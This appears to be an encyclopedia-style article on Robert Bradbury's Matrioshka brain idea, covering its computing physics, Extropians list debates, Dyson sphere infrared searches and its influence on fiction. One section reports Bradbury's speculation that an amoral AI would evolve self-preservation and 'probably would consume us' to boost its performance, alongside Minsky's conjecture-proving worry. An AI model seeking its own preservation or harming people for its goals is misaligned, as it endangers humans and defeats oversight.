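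How much communication delays matter depends on the problem. Checking a trillion unrelated cases needs almost no communication, but a calculation in which each step depends on distant results spends nearly all its time waiting for them. Bradbury suspected that communication might matter more than raw computation, because the human brain devotes so much of its structure to connections. For problems that need heavy communication, he was willing to give up most of the star's power and use a cluster of cold, planet-sized computers placed closer together. In the full design, he expected the inner layers to do most of the computing and the outer ones to hold most of the memory, with copies of frequently used data stored nearby.

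Davis also asked whether superconductors would get rid of the heat. Bradbury answered that resistance caused little of it and that most came from erasing bits. In this exchange he credited Landauer's principle to Hans Bremermann and Jacob Bekenstein. A reversible computer avoids the erasures, but running the whole calculation backward doubles the number of steps, and the memory needed for intermediate results grows with the length of the calculation.

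The extra steps take a long time in a machine this size. If a calculation needs ten crossings of a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit, it takes at least 2.8 hours. Undoing it would take another 2.8 hours, and the memory would stay occupied until then. Erasing the bits immediately would be quicker, but the machine would need bigger radiators to get rid of the heat, and these would spread the processors out again.

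### The ceiling on growth

The bounds that Bradbury named by mistake do matter for a different question, which the list debated from at least 1997 to 2001. Many members expected a "singularity", when minds smarter than humans would drive progress too fast for anyone to predict. Some wondered whether computing power could grow so steeply that it became infinite at some date. In October 1997 Sandberg replied that it could not, because Bekenstein had shown that a sphere of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Bremermann's bound also limits speed, to about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. A kilogram at that limit would be a hundred million times faster than Bradbury's whole Matrioshka brain, so builders would reach the limits set by heat and materials long before Bremermann's bound.

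In July 1999 Michael Lorrey argued that exponential growth might flatten out, and that the speed of light set the highest possible plateau. Bradbury agreed that there was a limit, and replied that this was why he thought evolution, in the usual sense, would stop there. They disagreed about whether anyone would go that far, and how soon.

Since growing outward brings diminishing returns, Bradbury expected superintelligences to try to become smaller and more efficient. In March 2001 he calculated that shrinking components from the size of atoms to the size of protons would fit 10^15 times as many into the same space. He stressed that he was not calling this feasible, and he disliked proposals that relied on physics nobody had observed. But growing larger could help with becoming smaller, because a very large computer might be powerful enough to work out how to build very small ones.

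Bradbury wrote less about what such minds would want. He assumed they would protect themselves and try to last as long as the universe allowed. They might lose interest in reproducing, because they could create and test variations of themselves in simulation. When they had nothing urgent to do, they could suspend themselves and use energy only to repair damage from cosmic rays. He also saw a possible problem for a mind living alone, which would have to find something to think about.

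### What he said about danger and human choice

Lorrey's main objection was that a civilization might decide not to build a Matrioshka brain and stay at a comfortable level. Bradbury answered on 10 July 1999, in *SETSIs*, that people who thought building one was a very bad idea still had a chance to persuade others. He said it would be too late once construction started, because building would take only weeks and political systems that depend on consensus adapt slowly. His example was the record industry's response to MP3s.

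Bradbury's argument depends on construction taking only weeks. Eighteen days later, he allowed 11 days for dismantling Mercury but 12 years for most of the other planets, so only the first shell could be built in weeks. That shell would capture all the Sun's power, which may be enough for his argument, but building it that quickly requires his fastest doubling times. If dismantling Mercury took 31 years, people would have decades to object, and the silicon route would give them centuries.

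He also doubted that objectors could win. In an earlier message, which Lorrey quoted, Bradbury argued that nearly every member of a civilization would have to agree to stop, and that some kind of "anti-technology-police" would have to deal with anyone who didn't. When Lorrey threatened to nuke him before he could transform himself, Bradbury answered that Lorrey would also have to nuke Bill Gates, Larry Ellison and many others, because removing one person would only pass the power to the next. He thought some people would accept far greater resources and others would decline them, and that those who declined would eventually die out. He put the difference in resources at a factor of more than 10^13, about the ratio of the Sun's output to humanity's energy use at the time.

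Lorrey pointed out that stone-age cultures still existed alongside modern ones. Bradbury accepted that the two could coexist, and he thought a superintelligence might choose to preserve its background culture. It would not have to use the Earth, because there was enough other material nearby. But he thought Lorrey was asking for much more than tolerance, since someone would eventually have to stop the Sun from becoming a red giant and burning the people who stayed behind. He noted that people do not give up walking in the forest for fear of stepping on nematodes.

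Bradbury wrote that an AI that developed by itself, without any morals, "probably would consume us" to improve its own performance, while a machine made from uploaded human minds might feel some nostalgia and leave the Earth alone. Lorrey insisted that any AI would develop a moral code because morality is objective. Bradbury thought an AI would evolve a drive to preserve itself, but he considered it "a very open question" whether it would develop a morality like ours. He also thought people might be able to program an AI with a morality more reliable than their own.

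Bradbury made these remarks while arguing that superintelligence was hard to avoid, not as a warning. In the same exchange he said that if he got a nanoassembler first, he would not stop until he had about 10^20 copies of himself. His known posts contain little else about the risks of AI. The next month, the fear that nanotechnology would destroy everything before anyone built a superintelligence came up in a thread titled *AI Researchers: Are They Evil?* He called this unlikely, because "Nanotech creates the SI", and turned to how much silicon the alternative would need. Other members treated the danger as a research problem. In October 2000 Yudkowsky was discussing "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals would keep it from harming people, and criticizing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's worry that a machine asked to prove a mathematical conjecture might wipe out humanity along the way. Bradbury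 had described much the same outcome a year earlier, but in his known posts he did not propose a way to prevent it.

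## The search for such machines, and Bradbury's influence

Bradbury thought that another civilization should have enclosed a star long ago. In their 2006 paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury cite an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is 6.4 billion years old, about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. A civilization that took as long to develop there as ours did here would have had nearly two billion years to enclose its star, which takes only centuries even on Bradbury's slower schedules. Yet astronomers have found no trace of any other civilization. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

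Bradbury thought the machines might well exist and that astronomers were looking for the wrong thing. He wanted them to look for infrared heat and for stars that had dimmed. Most searches listened for radio messages, which he did not expect advanced minds to send. He argued that such minds would have little to discuss with minds trillions of times less capable, and that a civilization 50,000 light-years away sees the Earth as it was 50,000 years ago, when nobody here could have received a message. The second reason is better because it does not depend on guessing what such minds find interesting.

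His argument assumes that technological civilizations arise fairly often. If only one appears in a galaxy every ten billion years, how quickly that civilization could build makes no difference.

### Could hidden stars be the dark matter?

Bradbury also suggested that astronomers had already detected the machines without recognizing them. Galaxies rotate too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together, so they must contain a lot of unseen matter, called dark matter. A shell around a star would block its visible light but not its gravity, so enough of these enclosed stars might look like dark matter.

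When Bradbury was writing, some observations seemed to support his idea. If a massive object passes in front of a distant star, its gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for a while. This effect, called microlensing, depends on the object's mass, so it can reveal objects that give off no light. *Non-particle dark matter* (2025) recounts that in the late 1990s a survey called MACHO saw more of these events than known stars could explain. The excess suggested that objects of roughly the Sun's mass made up tens of percent of the halo, the cloud of dark matter around the Milky Way.

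Longer surveys have since found no such excess. *No massive black holes in the Milky Way halo* (Mróz and Udalski, 2024) used 20 years of observations of nearly 80 million stars in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighboring galaxy. The survey found 16 events, according to *Eppur non si trovano* (2025), and known stars can account for them. Objects between 0.00018 and 6.3 times the Sun's mass can make up at most 1% of the dark matter.

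That still leaves room for hidden stars, since 1% of the Milky Way's dark matter is about 10 billion times the mass of the Sun. The limit also doesn't apply to very large shells. When an object of the Sun's mass in the halo bends light from a background star, the light passes roughly 10 AU from the object. A shell with a larger radius, which would be colder than about 125 kelvin, would block that light, and the star would vanish for months instead of brightening.

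The decisive objection comes from the early universe and applies to shells of any size. In the first few minutes after the Big Bang, nuclear reactions made deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and then turned most of it into helium. The more ordinary matter there was, the less deuterium survived, so astronomers can use the deuterium they see today to work out how much ordinary matter there is. It is only about a sixth of all matter, and building shells would change how it looks without adding to it. Astronomers get the same fraction from the cosmic background radiation, which also shows the effects of dark matter about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, before there were any stars to enclose.

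By 2006 Bradbury seems to have accepted this. His paper with Ćirković mentions "non-baryonic dark matter", meaning matter not made of ordinary atoms, as something advanced civilizations might learn to use.

The shells would also have to radiate away their heat. If the Milky Way's dark matter consisted of enclosed stars like the Sun, they would give off about 20 times as much power as all the galaxy's visible stars, nearly all of it in the infrared. Red dwarfs with half the Sun's mass are far fainter, but together they would still give off more power than the visible stars.

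Bradbury offered two more astronomical puzzles as evidence. In the 1990s, some globular clusters, which are dense balls of old stars, seemed to be older than the universe. Astronomers date a cluster by its brightest remaining ordinary stars, because bright stars die first. Hiding those stars would therefore make the cluster look older than it is. But better distance measurements lowered the estimated ages of the clusters, and the discovery that cosmic expansion is speeding up raised the estimated age of the universe. Current estimates are about 12 to 13 billion years for the clusters and 13.8 billion for the universe.

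The other puzzle was that distant supernovae, or exploding stars, looked about a fifth fainter than expected. The accelerating expansion explains this too, because it puts them farther away. Shells could not plausibly have blocked the light, because dimming it by a fifth over five billion light-years with shells a little wider than Mars's orbit would take hundreds of millions of them for every star.

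### What the infrared searches have found

Even if hidden stars are not the dark matter, some could exist, and the best way to find them is by their heat. A shell at 300 kelvin glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, and one at 30 kelvin at about 100 micrometers. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at wavelengths up to 22 micrometers, a range suited to finding shells near room temperature.

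The largest recent search of individual stars is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, started with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years). WISE had detected about 320,000 of them at both 12 and 22 micrometers. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars inside partial Dyson spheres, and about 11,000 stars closely matched a model. Most of the matches were young stars in dusty clouds, blended images or weak signals. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs, with extra infrared equal to about 7–17% of the star's output.

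The main suspicion was that the heat came from something behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy in the background can make an ordinary star seem to glow in the infrared. In *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), Andrew Blain estimated that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates by chance.

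Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the candidates, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, which accounts for the extra infrared. A Dyson sphere would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to distinguish from its star.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars to the list. They found that all ten look like normal red dwarfs, and could explain the extra infrared only in the two Webb cases. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked nine of the ten against older images. Candidates B and C had clear background contamination, A probably did, and E, F, H and J showed weaker signs. Radio observations had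 already traced the heat from the tenth, G, to an active galaxy.

That left D and I without obvious contamination, and Webb has since found a galaxy behind D. Only candidate I still shows no sign of a background source, but this is weak evidence that it has none, since D's galaxy also went undetected until Webb found it.

Other searches have looked for civilizations that enclose the stars of a whole galaxy. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modeled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies together. The dust matters because, like a swarm, it absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. A swarm would dim the starlight and add the same amount of power as heat. The team checked that it could recover artificial signals of this kind. It also summarized the earlier galaxy searches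 in the table.

| Search | Sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way stars, 2022 | over 100 million stars | at most about 1 star in 100,000 with a partial sphere, in the best case |
| Milky Way stars, 2024 | 5 million stars | 7 candidates, several since explained by galaxies |
| Galaxies, 2015 | about 100,000 sources | could exclude only swarms taking more than about 50–80% of the starlight |
| Very cold, fully enclosed galaxies, 2016 | about 3 million galaxies | none |
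| Galaxies, 2026 | about 20,000 galaxies | typical limit of 1.7–2.9% of the starlight, at 150–600 kelvin |
| Galaxies modeled in detail, 2026 | 129 galaxies | none; typical limit below 0.3% in quiet galaxies, for swarms above about 100 kelvin |

The galaxy searches are hard to reconcile with civilizations that spread through a galaxy and enclose most of its stars, but they don't rule out isolated machines. If only one star in 100,000 were enclosed, that would still be around a million stars in the Milky Way.

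The recent star searches are also poorly suited to Bradbury's own design. Project Hephaistos relies on detecting the star's light, which a complete Matrioshka brain would block. It searches for structures at 100 to 700 kelvin, a range that excludes both his coldest outer layers and a compact machine at 1,000 kelvin. Older searches with the IRAS satellite looked for complete spheres, at wavelengths up to 100 micrometers, and found no strong candidates among some 250,000 sources. Even a detection would not show whether the shells were nested, because only the outermost one would be visible.

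### Moving to the edge of the galaxy

In the 2006 paper, Ćirković and Bradbury tried to explain why advanced civilizations would be hard to find. They assumed that such civilizations come to care most about processing information, an idea they took from the historian Steven Dick. Starlight gets weaker toward the galaxy's edge, so solid objects there are colder and the Landauer limit is lower. The most advanced civilizations would therefore tend to move outward.

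Far from the center, the galaxy acts roughly like a single point of light. The starlight reaching an object falls with the square of the distance R, and the power the object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature T. At equilibrium,

T ∝ 1/√R

so the number of bits that a joule can erase grows as √R, until the cosmic background radiation stops the object from getting any colder. By this formula, doubling the distance would improve efficiency by about 41%.

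The improvement in the outer galaxy is small by the figures that Ćirković and Bradbury quote, though they call it considerable. They give the energy density near the Sun as 7 × 10^-13 ergs per cubic centimeter for starlight and 4 × 10^-13 for the background radiation. A large black object with no power source would settle at about 3.5 kelvin near the Sun. Outside the galaxy it would cool only to 2.7 kelvin, so it could erase at most 27% more bits per joule.

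A Matrioshka brain would gain almost nothing by moving to the edge of the galaxy, because its own waste heat sets its temperature. Near the Sun, a shell at 100 kelvin gives off nearly 700,000 times as much power as it absorbs from its surroundings, so the move would cool it by less than one part in a million. The surroundings matter much only for machines within a few degrees of the background temperature.

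The paper's other reasons for moving are stronger. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which could damage a civilization's equipment, are much less of a threat beyond about 50,000 light-years from the center, nearly twice the Sun's distance. But there is less material that far out. By the paper's own figure for how quickly heavy elements thin out, they would be about a third as common there as near the Sun. Ćirković and Bradbury replied that builders could fuse hydrogen into heavier elements and use the energy, which stars mostly waste. That may suit a very old civilization, but it would be a slow way to start for one that needs silicon and iron for its first shell.

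Wright later argued for small, hot machines, whose builders would have even less reason to move because the weak starlight between the stars would not matter at such temperatures. Garrett's argument for cold, thin swarms fits the 2006 paper's emphasis on efficiency better. But even at 12 kelvin, the surroundings in the Sun's neighborhood would supply less than 1% of the power the swarm gives off.

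The paper's idea of compact civilizations holds up better than its idea of migration. Ćirković and Bradbury compared advanced societies to city-states rather than empires, partly because signal delays make it hard to separate a piece of a large mind from the rest. This reasoning doesn't depend on the temperature of the galaxy. If civilizations stay compact, that would also explain why no one has found a galaxy full of Dyson spheres, but so would the absence of any civilizations that build them.

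They called it a "clear and testable prediction" that conventional radio searches would keep failing. This is a weak test, because the searches would also fail if nobody were there. They also proposed a better test, which is to look for large engineering projects around the edges of nearby spiral galaxies. Curtis and colleagues also recommend searching the outskirts of galaxies with little star formation, because a glowing black hole at a galaxy's center can look much like waste heat.

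### A broader kind of search

If advanced civilizations are compact and uninterested in talking, it makes sense to look for what they build. The 2006 paper argued for this, and Bradbury returned to it in the last study he worked on. He and his colleagues presented "Dysonian SETI" as a middle ground between radio searches and the view that searching wastes money. According to Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012), they wanted astronomers to look for artifacts, consider what artificial minds might become, accept a wider range of targets and work more closely with other fields.

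This approach lets astronomers search data that others have already collected and look at galaxies too distant for conversation. It also works whether or not anyone wants to be found. However, natural objects produce infrared too, a problem that Project Hephaistos ran into. Astronomers could tell from a radio message itself that someone had made it, but they need years of follow-up to rule out dust or a galaxy as the source of a warm spot.

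Ćirković probably coined the name "Dysonian" for such searches. He suggested it in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, several years before the joint 2006 paper. Wright (2018), in *Taxonomy and Jargon in SETI as an Interdisciplinary Field of Study*, named Bradbury as an advocate of the broader view and built on his ideas to organize the field's terminology. Clément Vidal reproduced the 2006 paper's comparison of the two kinds of search in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, still cites the paper.

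Infrared searches began before Bradbury wrote about them and owe more to Dyson. Bradbury's more distinctive contribution was to treat the builders as computers and ask what would make a computer efficient. Wright, Garrett and Gurses have all taken up versions of that question, even where they reject his answer.

### Philosophy and fiction

Dvorsky wrote that Bradbury's concepts influenced Sandberg, Bostrom, Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but gave no examples. Sandberg was working on similar ideas at the same time, so Bradbury's influence on him is hard to separate from collaboration.

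In his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom asked whether people might be living in a computer simulation run by a later civilization. To show that such a civilization would have enough computing power, he cited Bradbury's manuscript for a machine that could perform 10^42 operations per second. He gave its mass as about that of a large planet but left out that it would need the power of a whole star.

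The omission makes little difference to his argument. He estimated that simulating all the thoughts humans have ever had would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, so Bradbury's machine would need at most a millionth of a second. A machine a billion times slower would still finish in about 17 minutes. The argument requires a very large computer, but not nested shells or a particular estimate of their speed. The harder questions are whether a simulated brain would be conscious and whether anyone would choose to run the simulation.

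Novelists adopted both the name and the idea. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), machines take apart the planets of the inner solar system and turn them into a Matrioshka brain. Stross also used signal limits to explain the Fermi paradox. His advanced minds stay near home because they are unwilling to give up their fast connections. Bradbury expected civilizations to stay compact for a similar reason. Damien Broderick's *Godplayers*, published the same year, uses Matrioshka brains to simulate whole universes.

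Broderick also edited *Year Million*, the anthology with Bradbury's chapter. Reviews in the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times and Strange Horizons brought Bradbury's work to readers who had never seen the Extropians list. More recently, the animated series *Pantheon* combined his machine with Bostrom's question. A character spends thousands of years building a Matrioshka brain, then uses it to simulate billions of worlds in the hope of getting back the people she has lost.
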